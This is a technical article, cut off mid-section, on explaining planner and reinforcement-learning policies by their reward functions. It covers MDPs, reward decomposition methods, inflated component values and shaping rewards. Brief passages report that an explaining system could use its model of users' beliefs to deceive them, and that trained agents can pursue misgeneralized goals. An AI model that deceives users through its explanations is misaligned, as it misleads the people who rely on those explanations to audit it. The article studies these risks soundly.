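# Explaining planner policies in terms of their reward functions

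## What it means to explain a policy by its reward

A planner is a program that chooses actions by predicting their results. Many planners maximise a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step of behaviour, positive for what the designer wants and negative for what the designer wants to avoid. Explaining a planner's policy by its reward function means showing a person how these numbers, combined with the planner's predictions, lead to the action it takes. People need such explanations because a planner can maximise its reward without error and still do something its users neither expect nor understand. Researchers have produced them for undergraduates choosing courses, power plant operators in training and carers of people with dementia.

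### The Markov decision process

The standard model of planning under uncertainty is the Markov decision process (MDP). It describes a system that is always in one of a set of states. At each step the planner takes an action, collects a reward and arrives, with some probability, in a new state. The word "Markov" marks the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the system got there. Formally an MDP is a tuple $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$, where $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, define the remaining parts, and the quantities that follow from them, in much this way:

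- The transition model $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$, taken in state $s$, leads to state $s'$.
- The reward function $R(s, a)$ is the number that the planner collects for taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- A policy $\pi(s) = a$ is a rule that gives an action for every state. A plan lists one sequence of actions, whereas a policy also covers the states that the planner would rather not end up in.
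- The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward $t$ steps ahead has the weight $\gamma^t$, so the value of following policy $\pi$ from state $s_0$ is $V^\pi(s_0) = E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(s_t))\right]$.
- The action value, or Q-value, is the expected total reward of taking action $a$ now and following policy $\pi$ afterwards: $Q^\pi(s, a) = R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^\pi(s')$.

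The discount is probably the hardest of these to explain to a layperson. Khan and colleagues offer an equivalent interpretation, in which $1 - \gamma$ is the chance that the process stops at each step. Their model of an assistant that prompts people with dementia through handwashing has a discount factor of 0.95, as if each step had a 5% chance of being the last. A reward twenty steps ahead then counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. A task with a fixed end does not need discounting, and their course-advising model, which covers three terms, has none. They caution that the explanation may look odd to users when a designer discounts an endless task only to make computation easier.

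The action value is the central quantity for explanation because an optimal policy takes, in each state, an action with the largest action value: $\pi^*(s) \in \arg\max_a Q^{\pi^*}(s, a)$. Much of that value may come from rewards well in the future. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) describes a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. Someone watching the network then could not see the reason, because the benefit came only in the evening, when demand peaked and the network no longer had the flexibility to make the change.

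### A delivery robot

For example, a delivery robot might lose 1 point for each minute of travel, 20 for each collision and 5 for each private room it enters. Its reward is the sum of three components for time, collisions and privacy. The robot can reach its destination through a hall, through some offices or along a path outside the building.

| Route | Minutes | Expected collisions | Private rooms | Expected total reward |
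|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 6 | 0.4 | 0 | −14 |
| Offices | 5 | 0 | 2 | −15 |
| Outside path | 12 | 0.05 | 0 | −13 |

An expected 0.4 collisions means the robot would average four collisions in ten trips through the hall. This figure comes from the transition model, while the reward function sets the penalty of 20 per collision. Since every trip ends, the planner needs no discount ($\gamma = 1$), and the action value of the hall is −(6 × 1) − (0.4 × 20) = −14. The outside path has the highest action value, −13, so the robot takes it. The person waiting for the parcel sees the robot leave the building for a route twice as long as the hall.

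### Why "it has the highest expected reward" is no explanation

Suppose that person asks why, and is told that the outside path has the highest expected reward. This is true, but it would also be true of anything else the robot did, because an optimal action is by definition one with the highest expected reward. If the designer had set the collision penalty at 10, the hall would total −10, the outside path −12.5 and the offices still −15. The robot would then drive through the hall, and the same answer would apply. It would also apply if the penalty stayed at 20 but the hall were quieter, with 0.2 expected collisions, which also brings the hall to −10. Someone who hears the answer cannot tell which of these situations holds, and so learns nothing about the actual one.

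Khan and colleagues therefore treat explaining a decision as explaining why the action has the highest expected utility. They see two obstacles. People find it hard to estimate the probability of an event several steps away, and utilities usually express a preference among states rather than something easier to grasp, such as money or minutes. Showing users the whole calculation does not help either, because the course-advising model has 117.4 million states and a standard solution method repeatedly updates the values of states until they settle.

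Fox and colleagues give a similar warning about planners that work towards a goal. In their view, "Because it got me closer to the goal" does not answer the question "Why did you do that?" Someone who asks for an explanation wants knowledge that they believe the system has and they lack. In the robot's case, this might be the penalty for a collision or the number of people in the hall.

The user might also have trouble with the arithmetic. In *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) distinguish users who cannot work out what follows from the planner's model from users who hold a different model. Someone who knows the penalties and the collision rates may still need help with the calculation. Someone who wrongly believes that the hall is empty at that hour can calculate correctly and still expect the robot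 to go through it. In that case the explanation has to correct the belief, which the literature calls model reconciliation. If the user already has the right model and can reason with it, Chakraborti and colleagues see no need for an explanation.

### Accepting, predicting and auditing

What an explanation must contain also depends on what the person will do with it. The person may have to accept a decision, predict the next one, or audit the objective by checking whether the planner is maximising the right thing. Klein (1987) drew an early version of this distinction in his doctoral proposal, *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices*. He contrasted a model that prescribes choices, which people will follow only if its justifications convince them, with a model that describes and predicts choices. However, the choices he wanted to predict were people's own rather than a planner's.

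If the goal is for people to accept a decision, a short reason may be enough, such as that the hall is busy and collisions carry a large penalty. The natural test is to ask people whether they agree with the decision before and after they read the explanation. In the course-advising study of Khan and colleagues, students at first disagreed with 26 of 111 recommendations, and the explanation changed their minds in nine of those cases. Most of the other disagreements involved a factor that the model left out. These count as failures in a test of acceptance, but the students had in effect found a gap in the objective, which an auditor would want to know about.

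Acceptance is also weak evidence of understanding, since people accept explanations that persuade them. Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1988), in *A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice*, built a program that justified medical decisions to physicians in English, without formulas, probabilities or utilities. They suggest, plausibly, that clinicians may find such explanations more persuasive, but a physician could not use them to check the probabilities or utilities. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, point out that a system that models its users' beliefs to explain itself can use the same model to deceive them.

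Forward prediction, in which the user says what the planner will do before seeing it act, is harder. Suppose that at night the hall is nearly empty and expected collisions fall to 0.05, so the hall's total reward is now −7 and the robot drives through it. A user who concluded from the daytime trip that "it likes to go outside" will predict the wrong route, but one who knows the three reward weights and thinks to ask how busy the hall is can predict the right one.

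Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues report something close to such a test in *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*. Ten people practised controlling a simulated power plant with an assistant that recommended actions, and only some of them received explanations. Those who did performed better when they later faced similar situations without the assistant. The experiment was small, and an expert had written the explanations by hand. It measured how well people ran the plant rather than how well they could predict an optimal policy, though the two overlap.

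An audit needs different information again. If the designer meant to set the collision penalty at 20 but typed 2, the hall totals −6.8 and the outside path −12.1, so the robot drives through the crowd. The hall is still the best route under the reward function, so an explanation that it has the best total is correct but doesn't reveal the error. To find the error, an auditor has to see the collision penalty. The auditor also has to know what the reward function leaves out, such as a penalty for a parcel that gets wet on the outside path. The right test of an explanation for audits is whether people notice the fault when given a planner with a faulty objective.

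Klein had met this problem while working on JESQ, a program that managed the disk space for queued jobs on IBM mainframes and ran for most of a year at the company's Watson Research Center. Its actions were reasonable and the operations staff liked it. But its designers had rated the desirability of each action at one of three priority levels, and had left the reasons for those ratings (cost, speed, the operator's convenience, user satisfaction) out of the program. The only justification it could have given for an action was its priority level, so operations managers could not judge whether the program reflected their installation's goals. Klein's remedy was an explicit model of choice, in which the program represents the factors behind a decision and combines them by a stated rule. A reward function with named components is a model of this kind.

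### Planners and trained policies

Explaining a policy by its reward function assumes that the system uses that function when it acts. A planner does, because it computes action values from the reward function and takes the best action. If someone lowers the penalty for a collision from 20 to 10 and runs the planner again, the robot switches to the hall. The reward function is therefore a cause of the action in the ordinary sense that changing it changes the action. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its formal definition of an agent on a related test, which is roughly whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

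In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the reward function scores behaviour during training, and a learning algorithm uses the scores to adjust the policy, often a neural network. After training, such a network maps observations to actions without using the reward, so changing the penalty for collisions has no effect until someone retrains the network. Because the reward shaped the policy, it is evidence about the policy's goal, but that goal may differ from the reward.

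*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives the example of a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. In training, going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese. A mouse that has learnt to go to the corner will still go there when the cheese is elsewhere. It will then be false to say that the mouse turned left to reach the cheese, even though it was rewarded for reaching cheese in training.

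They also prove a condition under which training can produce a corner-seeking policy. Scale the total reward so that it lies between 0 and 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of training mazes in which the mouse can lose reward by pursuing the corner. A policy that always pursues the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Training never finds the exact optimum, so suppose it may return any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, it may return the corner-seeking policy. The theorem shows that the wrong goal is possible but does not estimate how often it occurs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show that, in theory, training on the mazes where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible result prevents the problem. In their experiments, methods of this type reduced it but did not always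 remove it.

The goals that trained agents acquire can be quite orderly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step. Some agents then had a second round of training with a different target. The researchers next placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one each agent reached first, a choice that the training reward did not determine. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would favour in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour, and agents were still somewhat drawn to features of the first target after the second round. An explanation that cited only the latest reward function would miss this influence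 of earlier training. The mazes are a simple setting, so the figures should not be applied to larger systems. Still, the result suggests that one can describe some trained policies by their goals if one looks for those goals in the behaviour and the training history as well as in the reward function.

Some systems fall in between, such as an agent that learns estimates of its action values and takes the action with the highest estimate. The estimates determine the choice, but they may be wrong about the rewards that follow. An explanation is faithful if the choice depends on the numbers it reports and those numbers also describe the later behaviour correctly. For the delivery robot, the first condition holds if the explanation reports the planner's own totals. The second depends on the transition model. If the hall is busier than the model assumes, the figure of 0.4 collisions is still the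 true reason for the robot's choice, but it doesn't accurately predict what happens on trips through the hall.

### Origins

Early expert systems such as the medical program MYCIN explained their advice by showing a trace of their reasoning. Decision theory offered no such readable trace, so in the 1980s several researchers looked for other ways to explain its advice. Klein proposed a program that would justify choices based on a weighted sum of attributes, a precursor of today's reward components, while Langlotz and colleagues worked on decision trees for physicians. Klein and Shortliffe continued this work in *A framework for explaining decision-theoretic advice* (1995). From about 2007, Elizalde and colleagues worked on explaining MDP policies. Their program picked out the state variable with the greatest effect on expected reward, and its choice matched an expert's in all ten cases they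 compared. In 2009, Khan and colleagues followed with explanations that included effects beyond the next step. Fox and colleagues presented Explainable Planning (XAIP) as a research programme in 2017, partly in response to an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency, that dealt mainly with machine learning. A dedicated workshop at the main conference on automated planning followed, and *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes growing interest since then. The exchange with research on trained agents is less developed, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends that people who explain such agents make more use of the work on planning.

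## Dividing an action's value among the reward components

Reward decomposition splits an action's value into one value for each reward component, so that an explanation can show how two actions differ on each component. The person waiting for the parcel learns little from the delivery robot's totals of −13 for the outside path and −14 for the hall, but does understand the minutes, collisions and private rooms that make up each total.

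Earlier researchers divided rewards mainly to make agents learn faster. Erwig, Fern and colleagues used the division for explanation in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. They studied programs in which the programmer leaves some decisions to reinforcement learning, and they trained a separate action-value function for each type of reward. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues then examined, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, which ways of learning those functions give numbers that can safely be used in an explanation, and reported that many earlier algorithms did not.

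### The procedure

For a planner that knows its transition model, decomposition is simple. The reward function has to be a sum of components, $R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a)$. The procedure is then:

1. Solve the MDP for the whole reward and obtain the optimal policy $\pi^*$.
2. Hold this policy fixed and evaluate it once for each component, counting only that component's rewards: $Q_c^{\pi^*}(s,a) = R_c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, Q_c^{\pi^*}(s', \pi^*(s'))$.
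3. Subtract the component values of one action from those of another.

Evaluating a fixed policy involves no choice between actions, so step 2 only requires solving a set of linear equations. The equations have the same coefficients for every component and differ only in the rewards, so an extra component adds little computation once the planner has its policy.

The component values add up to the action value because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations:

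$$\sum_c Q_c^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_c E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big] = E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_c R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big] = Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

This holds for any policy, optimal or not, as long as every component uses the same policy, transition model and discount factor. For the robot it gives these values:

| Route | Time | Collisions | Privacy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | −6 | −8 | 0 | −14 |
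| Offices | −5 | 0 | −10 | −15 |
| Outside path | −12 | −1 | 0 | −13 |

To explain why the planner prefers action $a_1$ to action $a_2$, Juozapaitis and colleagues take the difference for each component, $\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$. They call the list of differences a reward difference explanation and draw it as a bar chart with one bar for each component. For the outside path against the hall, the differences are −6 for time, +7 for collisions and 0 for privacy, which add up to +1. In words, the outside path takes six minutes longer but saves 7 points in expected collisions. The person can now disagree with something specific, for instance by objecting that six minutes matter more to them than that. They can also see that the decision was close. (With many components the chart becomes crowded, and Juozapaitis and colleagues also pick out a smallest set of bars that settles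 the comparison.)

A bar still combines the weight of an event with how often the planner expects it. Halving the collision penalty would cut the collision difference to +3.5, and halving the expected collisions in the hall would cut it to +3. These changes, one to the objective and the other to the prediction, would produce almost identical charts. Printing the factors beside the bar (20 points × 0.35 fewer collisions = 7) would distinguish them.

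Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) encountered this in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* when they trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man. A normal pill earned 1 point, a power pill 5 and a blue ghost between 20 and 160. The agent trained on these rewards without further weighting still concentrated on normal pills, because the labyrinth contains so many of them. The researchers had to observe each agent's action values and moves over several full games to establish what it preferred.

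Users may also misread the value of the rejected action, which is the value of entering the hall and following the optimal policy from there. In the table, the robot commits itself to a route when it sets off. Suppose instead that it can turn round just inside the hall, losing two minutes, and that the hall is so crowded that driving through would bring one expected collision, for a total of −26. A robot that entered would turn back and take the outside path, so the value of entering is −2 − 13 = −15. The differences are then +2 for time and 0 for collisions, and the chart shows that the robot avoids the hall to save two minutes. That is correct, but the person asked about driving through the hall, and the chart doesn't show the collisions that rule this out.

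### One policy for every component

Running the planner three times, once on each component, cannot replace the separate evaluation in step 2, because each run can choose a different route. For the robot in the depot, about to set off, the best possible values for time and collisions are −5 and 0, both through the offices. The best value for privacy is 0, by either of the other routes. These values add up to −5, but no single route achieves all three, and the best total for any route is −13.

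This inflation can also change the decision. Suppose an agent can either take a safe action worth 12 points, which ends the task, or move to a fork. At the fork, it can turn left for 10 points of component one or right for 10 points of component two, and either turn ends the task. Rewards are not discounted.

| Action | Component one | Component two | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the fork, each component evaluated under its own best turn | 10 | 10 | 20 |
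| Go to the fork, both evaluated under a policy that turns left | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Take the safe action | | | 12 |

An agent that adds up the separate optima compares 20 with 12, goes to the fork and collects 10. Its explanation is also wrong, because the chart for the fork shows 10 points for each component. The error disappears once the agent reaches the fork, where a left turn is worth 10 + 0 and a right turn 0 + 10. The user sees the predicted total drop from 20 to 10 although nothing unexpected has happened.

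In general, the sum of the separate maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sum, $\sum_c \max_a Q_c(s,a) \geq \max_a \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$, and it is larger whenever no single action is best for all components. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, prove that summing the separate maxima inflates action values and show how it can stop an agent from acting. If the fork also has an action that does nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9, each component evaluated on its own can still collect its 10 points one step later. Waiting therefore appears to be worth 9 + 9 = 18, while either turn is worth 10. The agent waits, faces the same choice again and waits forever. With two equal rewards, this happens at any discount factor above 0.5.

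Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor, and they also observed attractors in experiments with their game Pac-Boy. An agent collects fruit in a maze of 76 positions while avoiding two ghosts that move at random, and each possible fruit position has its own value function. With separate maximisation and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. A discount factor of 0.4 prevented this, but it also gave distant fruit almost no value, and the agent became unstable when the researchers added noise to the rewards. When they instead evaluated each component under the whole agent's policy, the agent played almost optimally with a discount factor of 0.9.

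They also prove that this last method reaches the optimal policy if every component's value function takes the full state as input. For example, the collision component needs the parcel's deadline as an input, even though collisions may depend only on where the people are, because the deadline affects which route the robot takes and therefore how many collisions it will have. If a designer leaves the deadline out, the value function cannot reliably account for the robot's later actions, and the proof no longer applies.

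### Which update rule an agent uses

A planner can avoid inflated sums by following the three steps. A learning agent may or may not produce them, depending on which next action its training algorithm uses to update its estimates. The agent repeatedly takes an action $a$ in state $s$, observes a reward $r_c$ for each component and arrives in state $s'$. It then moves its estimate $Q_c(s,a)$ towards $r_c + \gamma Q_c(s',a')$, where $a'$ is that next action. The choice of $a'$ determines which policy the component values describe.

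| Rule | Next action $a'$ | What the values describe |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reward architecture (HRA) | Best for component $c$ alone | A different policy for each component |
| HRA, random-policy version | Average over all actions | An agent that moves at random |
| Decomposed SARSA | The action taken in training, including random exploration | The exploring agent |
| Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) | Best for the sum of the components | The policy that the finished agent follows |

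Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) introduced the hybrid reward architecture in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted value functions that a network could learn easily, and accepted that the resulting policy would generally not be optimal. In the architecture's standard form, each component is updated using its own best next action, so the sum of the components' values can be too high.

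They also tried evaluating every component under a policy that picks actions at random. All components then share one policy, so their values add up correctly. This was the version that beat human players at Ms. Pac-Man, scoring 25,304 against their 15,693 when every game began from the same position. Its values would be misleading as an explanation, though, because the value for a pellet reflects how soon Ms. Pac-Man would reach it by moving at random, which the finished agent doesn't do. Laroche and colleagues found that values of this kind make an agent too cautious near danger. For example, it would avoid a bridge because random steps there often lead to a fall.

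Decomposed SARSA goes back to a 2003 design called Q-decomposition, in which several subagents each learn action values for their own reward and a central arbitrator picks the action whose values have the largest sum. The 2003 paper noted that separate Q-learning by the subagents gives worse behaviour overall. Juozapaitis and colleagues wanted values for the final policy without the effects of exploration, and they found a suitable rule in an algorithm for teams of agents. They proved that drQ converges to the optimal policy and to the correct value for each component. The proof covers agents that store a separate number for every state and action, and the evidence for agents that use neural networks is experimental.

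One of their experiments gives an example of an inflated chart. In a small grid world with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure, an episode ends when the agent reaches a treasure, a monster or a cliff. The HRA agent stood directly below the large treasure and kept moving into the adjacent wall until time ran out. Its component values showed that it predicted both the treasure and some gold for every action that did not end the episode, because it could still reach either one. Taking the treasure would end the episode and lose the gold. This is another case of the do-nothing problem, which the total value alone would not have revealed. Juozapaitis and colleagues also calculated the true component values of each agent's policy. The values learned by drQ and decomposed SARSA were very close to these, while HRA's were far off.

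In a second task, landing a simulated spacecraft, the HRA agent preferred crashing to firing its engine, and its chart showed that this was because crashing reduced fuel and other penalties. The decomposition also exposed a training error, in which some components that could only be penalties had large positive estimated values. The researchers traced this to the optimiser, which produced small positive estimates early in training that later updates amplified. Anyone inspecting a decomposed agent can run the same check, since the true value of a component made only of penalties can never be positive.

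The update rule also affects how to interpret later studies. Septon and colleagues built their explanations on HRA and write that the update uses the output for each component individually. This suggests that each component has its own best next action, so their charts may contain inflated values. In their driving task, the agent earned separate rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-most lane. A car cannot keep changing lanes while staying in the right-most one, but bars maximised separately would include rewards for both. Septon and colleagues argue that reward decomposition is faithful because it is built into the agent's decisions, unlike methods that analyse a network after training. The agent does use these values to choose its actions, but a faithful explanation must also describe its later behaviour correctly, which inflated values fail to do. The charts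 may still have served the study's purpose, because participants had to identify each agent's priorities rather than forecast its rewards.

An architecture with one output per component does not determine how the next action $a'$ is chosen. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares HRA with RD², a later method that has a similar architecture but chooses the next action by the sum of the component values. To tell which rule a method uses, a reader has to find the line in the algorithm that selects $a'$.

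### Values learned while exploring

Learning from exploratory actions can make component values too pessimistic, whereas separate maximisation makes them too optimistic. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) used decomposed SARSA to train an agent on a small strategy game in which it had to attack one of four quadrants every turn. The six reward components included damage to friendly forts. The trained agent appeared never to attack a friendly unit unless it had no other option, yet the bars showing the value of the friendly-damage component were often strongly negative, even for attacks on enemies.

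The researchers traced this to the training. While learning, the agent acted at random on 90% of turns at first, falling to 10%, and some of those actions hit friends. Decomposed SARSA includes these accidents in its values. The trained agent no longer acts at random, so it predicts losses that do not occur.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose every future map has one friendly quadrant among the four, and an agent loses 100 points for attacking it. An agent that picks at random on 10% of its turns hits the friend on 2.5% of them and so loses an average of 2.5 points a turn. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Anderson and colleagues used, the losses on all later turns add up to 2.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 22.5 points. A bar of −22.5 for friendly damage would therefore appear beside an attack on an enemy, when the correct value is 0.

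The false loss distorts the comparison between actions when one action keeps the agent alive longer, because a longer life contains more imagined accidents. If the loss were the same for every action, it would cancel out. In the calculation above, an attack that destroyed the agent at once would avoid the whole 22.5 points. The participant who described the agent best gave a similar account, in which the agent had come to give its own destruction a positive value and so attacked the largest and healthiest base to take the most damage.

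Anderson and colleagues call the fault "paranoia". Only 8 of their 124 participants pointed it out, and all 8 had seen reward bars. One of them wrote that the agent "appears to be afraid of what might happen" on a map with four friendly forts. Two of the study's four groups saw reward bars, so most participants who had the necessary information still missed the fault. To find it, they had to compare the bars with what the agent went on to do.

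Reducing exploration only partly solves the problem. An explanation needs accurate values for the actions that the agent rejects, and as Juozapaitis and colleagues point out, the agent has to try those actions to learn their values. Their rule lets the agent explore as much as it needs, because each update uses the next action with the highest summed value, regardless of which action the agent took next. A planner with a known transition model does not need to explore, but an engineer who estimates its component values from logged trips should check that the logs come from the current policy.

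### The choice of components

Even correct component values depend on how the designer has divided the reward. Suppose that three of the twelve minutes on the outside path are slow because the robot has to creep round a blind corner. The designer could book those minutes under safety, together with collisions, instead of under time. Nothing changes in the reward, the totals or the policy, but the explanation does:

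| Outside path minus hall | Time | Collisions or safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All minutes booked under time | −6 | +7 | +1 |
| Three slow minutes booked under safety | −3 | +4 | +1 |

A user who sees the first chart may think that the robot gives up a lot of time for safety, while the second chart makes the sacrifice look small. Both charts are correct because, as van Seijen and colleagues note, a reward function has infinitely many decompositions. Adding any function $g(s,a)$ to one component and subtracting it from another leaves the sum unchanged, so one cannot determine from the policy which division is right. A designer could make the robot look more or less cautious by choosing a different division, without changing any of its decisions.

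The best way to divide the reward also depends on the purpose. Van Seijen and colleagues look for components that each depend on only a few state variables, because a network learns these more easily. They used one component for each of the ten possible fruit locations in one task, and one for each pellet in Ms. Pac-Man. A chart with a bar for every pellet would explain very little. Components used for explanation should match things the user can name and might want to trade off against each other. Their definitions must also stay the same from one explanation to the next, or a user who has learned what "safety" covers will misread the next chart.

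The components should also cover the whole reward. In the driving task of Septon and colleagues, every agent lost 3 points for a crash, but the three components corresponded only to the positive rewards, so no bar showed participants how much the risk of a crash contributed to an action's value.

Some rewards have no natural division among components. If a collision subtracts 20 points, but 40 when the robot is already late, the extra 20 depends on both the collision and the lateness. The designer has to assign it to one of them by convention or give it its own bar.

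Language models can now propose the components. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives a language model the Python code of a reward function and a short description of the system, and the model returns code that computes each component separately and gives it a concise name. This is convenient when the reward function is long and wasn't written to be explained. An engineer should use a program to check that the components add up to the original reward on every step. But both versions of the robot's chart would pass that check, so a person who knows the task still has to judge whether the names describe what the code counts.

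### Shaping rewards

Designers often add shaping rewards, which are only meant to help an agent learn, such as a small reward for getting closer to the destination. They complicate explanations because they are part of the action values even though the user did not ask for them.

One kind does little harm. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the agent $F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Van Seijen and colleagues credit Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with the result that such potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The reason becomes clear when the shaping reward has a component of its own. Starting in $s_0$ with action $a$ and ending after $T$ steps, its value is

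$$Q_F^{\pi}(s_0,a) = E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big)\Big] = E\big[\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)\big] - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. The remaining $\Phi(s_T)$ term is 0 if the designer sets the potential to 0 wherever the task can end. In an endless task, it shrinks to 0 if the discount factor is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Either way, this leaves $Q_F^{\pi}(s_0,a) = -\Phi(s_0)$, which does not depend on the action. The bar for shaping is therefore the same for every action, and its difference between any two actions is 0.

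For the delivery robot, let the potential be minus the number of minutes to the destination by the quickest route. It is −5 at the start and 0 at the end, so every route earns a total of 5 points for progress. The outside path loses points while it leads away from the destination but earns them back later. The totals become −9 for the hall, −10 for the offices and −8 for the outside path, and the differences between them do not change.

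The bars can still mislead. If the designer counts progress under time, the time value for the offices is −5 + 5 = 0, as though that route took no time. The difference in time value between the outside path and the hall is still −6, so differences are safer to show than separate bars when a reward function contains shaping. Showing differences does not protect against a change like the slow minutes, which affected only one route.

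Many rewards that designers call shaping are not potential-based. Van Seijen and colleagues use the term for a 1,000-point penalty they added for touching a ghost. This penalty is a new objective and does change the differences. In the spacecraft task, Juozapaitis and colleagues gave separate components to the shaping rewards for distance from the landing pad, speed, angle and contact with the ground. To their surprise, these rewards almost entirely determined what the agent did. Even close to the pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the choice between firing the main engine and doing nothing depended on the speed and distance rewards.

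By the derivation above, if the rewards had been potential-based and the potential had been 0 at every ending, correctly learned differences for these components would have been 0. Large differences mean that the rewards do not meet those conditions or that the agent has not learned their values accurately. In both cases the shaping influences the agent's choices, which its designers did not intend. Giving shaping its own component is therefore a simple way to test whether it is harmless.

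### Dividing the value by time

An action value can also be split by when the rewards arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, going down is worth 3.52 and going up 3.26. Split by step, the values are:

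| Direction | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later | 4 steps later | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

Without discounting, both directions would be worth 4, so the drone moves down only because the coins come sooner. Splitting the value into coins and treasure would show the user that the two routes earn different rewards, but not that the discount factor determined the choice.

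A planner can compute this split without new theory. Starting from the present state and action, it calculates the probability of being in each state after one step, two steps and so on under its policy, and multiplies these probabilities by the rewards. Towers and colleagues do the equivalent for trained agents by changing the network to predict each of the next $N$ rewards, with one further output for all later rewards. Their update uses the next action with the highest total over all time steps, so it avoids the inflation seen in HRA. They retrained existing agents for three Atari games this way, and the agents came close to their original scores. For long tasks, one output can cover several steps, but the timing is then less exact.

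*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) combines the two divisions, with one value for each component at each future step. It requires the total reward to be a linear function of the components. Applied to the robot, and assuming that the risk of a collision is spread evenly along each route, the combined division gives these differences between the outside path and the hall:

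| Outside path minus hall | Minutes 1–6 | Minutes 7–12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Collisions | +7.5 | −0.5 | +7 |
| Total | +7.5 | −6.5 | +1 |

The outside path is better for the first six minutes, because the robot is not among people, and worse for the next six, because the robot would already have arrived if it had gone through the hall. This form suits decisions whose benefit comes late, such as the electricity planner's early reversal of the current. But it still averages over possible futures, so the user cannot tell from the table whether an expected reward of 5 at some step means a certain 5 or an even chance of 10 or nothing.

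### Removing a component

A user can also test directly whether a component affected a decomposed agent's choice, by leaving that component out of the sum and seeing whether the action changes. *Strategy Masking* (2025) uses this kind of omission to control agents. The agent learns separate values for different kinds of behaviour, and the user masks some of them at decision time to steer it away from unwanted behaviour.

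If the user applies the mask only after training, the remaining values may no longer predict what will happen. They were learned for an agent that keeps following the complete policy, and a masked agent does not. For a planner, it is safer to set the component to zero and solve the problem again.

The robot chooses a route only once, so the complication does not arise. Without the collision component, the hall has the best total, −6, and the robot drives through it. Without the privacy component, the offices have the best total, −5, and the robot goes through them. So privacy affects the robot's choice of the outside path, even though the privacy bar is 0 when that path is compared with the hall.

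## Finding the fewest facts that justify an action

A full list of the terms that make up an action's value can be too long to read easily. A minimal sufficient explanation is the smallest set of these terms that is enough to show that the chosen action is better. Khan and colleagues introduced the idea for planners in 2009, and their explanations have to show that the action is better than every alternative. Erwig and colleagues, and then Juozapaitis and colleagues, adapted it to compare only two actions, which usually gives a shorter list.

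### Value as frequency times reward

Khan and colleagues add up an action's value state by state rather than step by step. They multiply the expected number of visits to each state by the reward there, then sum the results. The delivery robot's figures already have this form, since 0.4 expected collisions at −20 points each make −8.

The expected number of visits to a state is its occupancy frequency. For a planner that starts in $s_0$ and follows policy $\pi$, it is

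$$\lambda^\pi_{s_0}(s') = \delta(s', s_0) + \gamma \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, \lambda^\pi_{s_0}(s)$$

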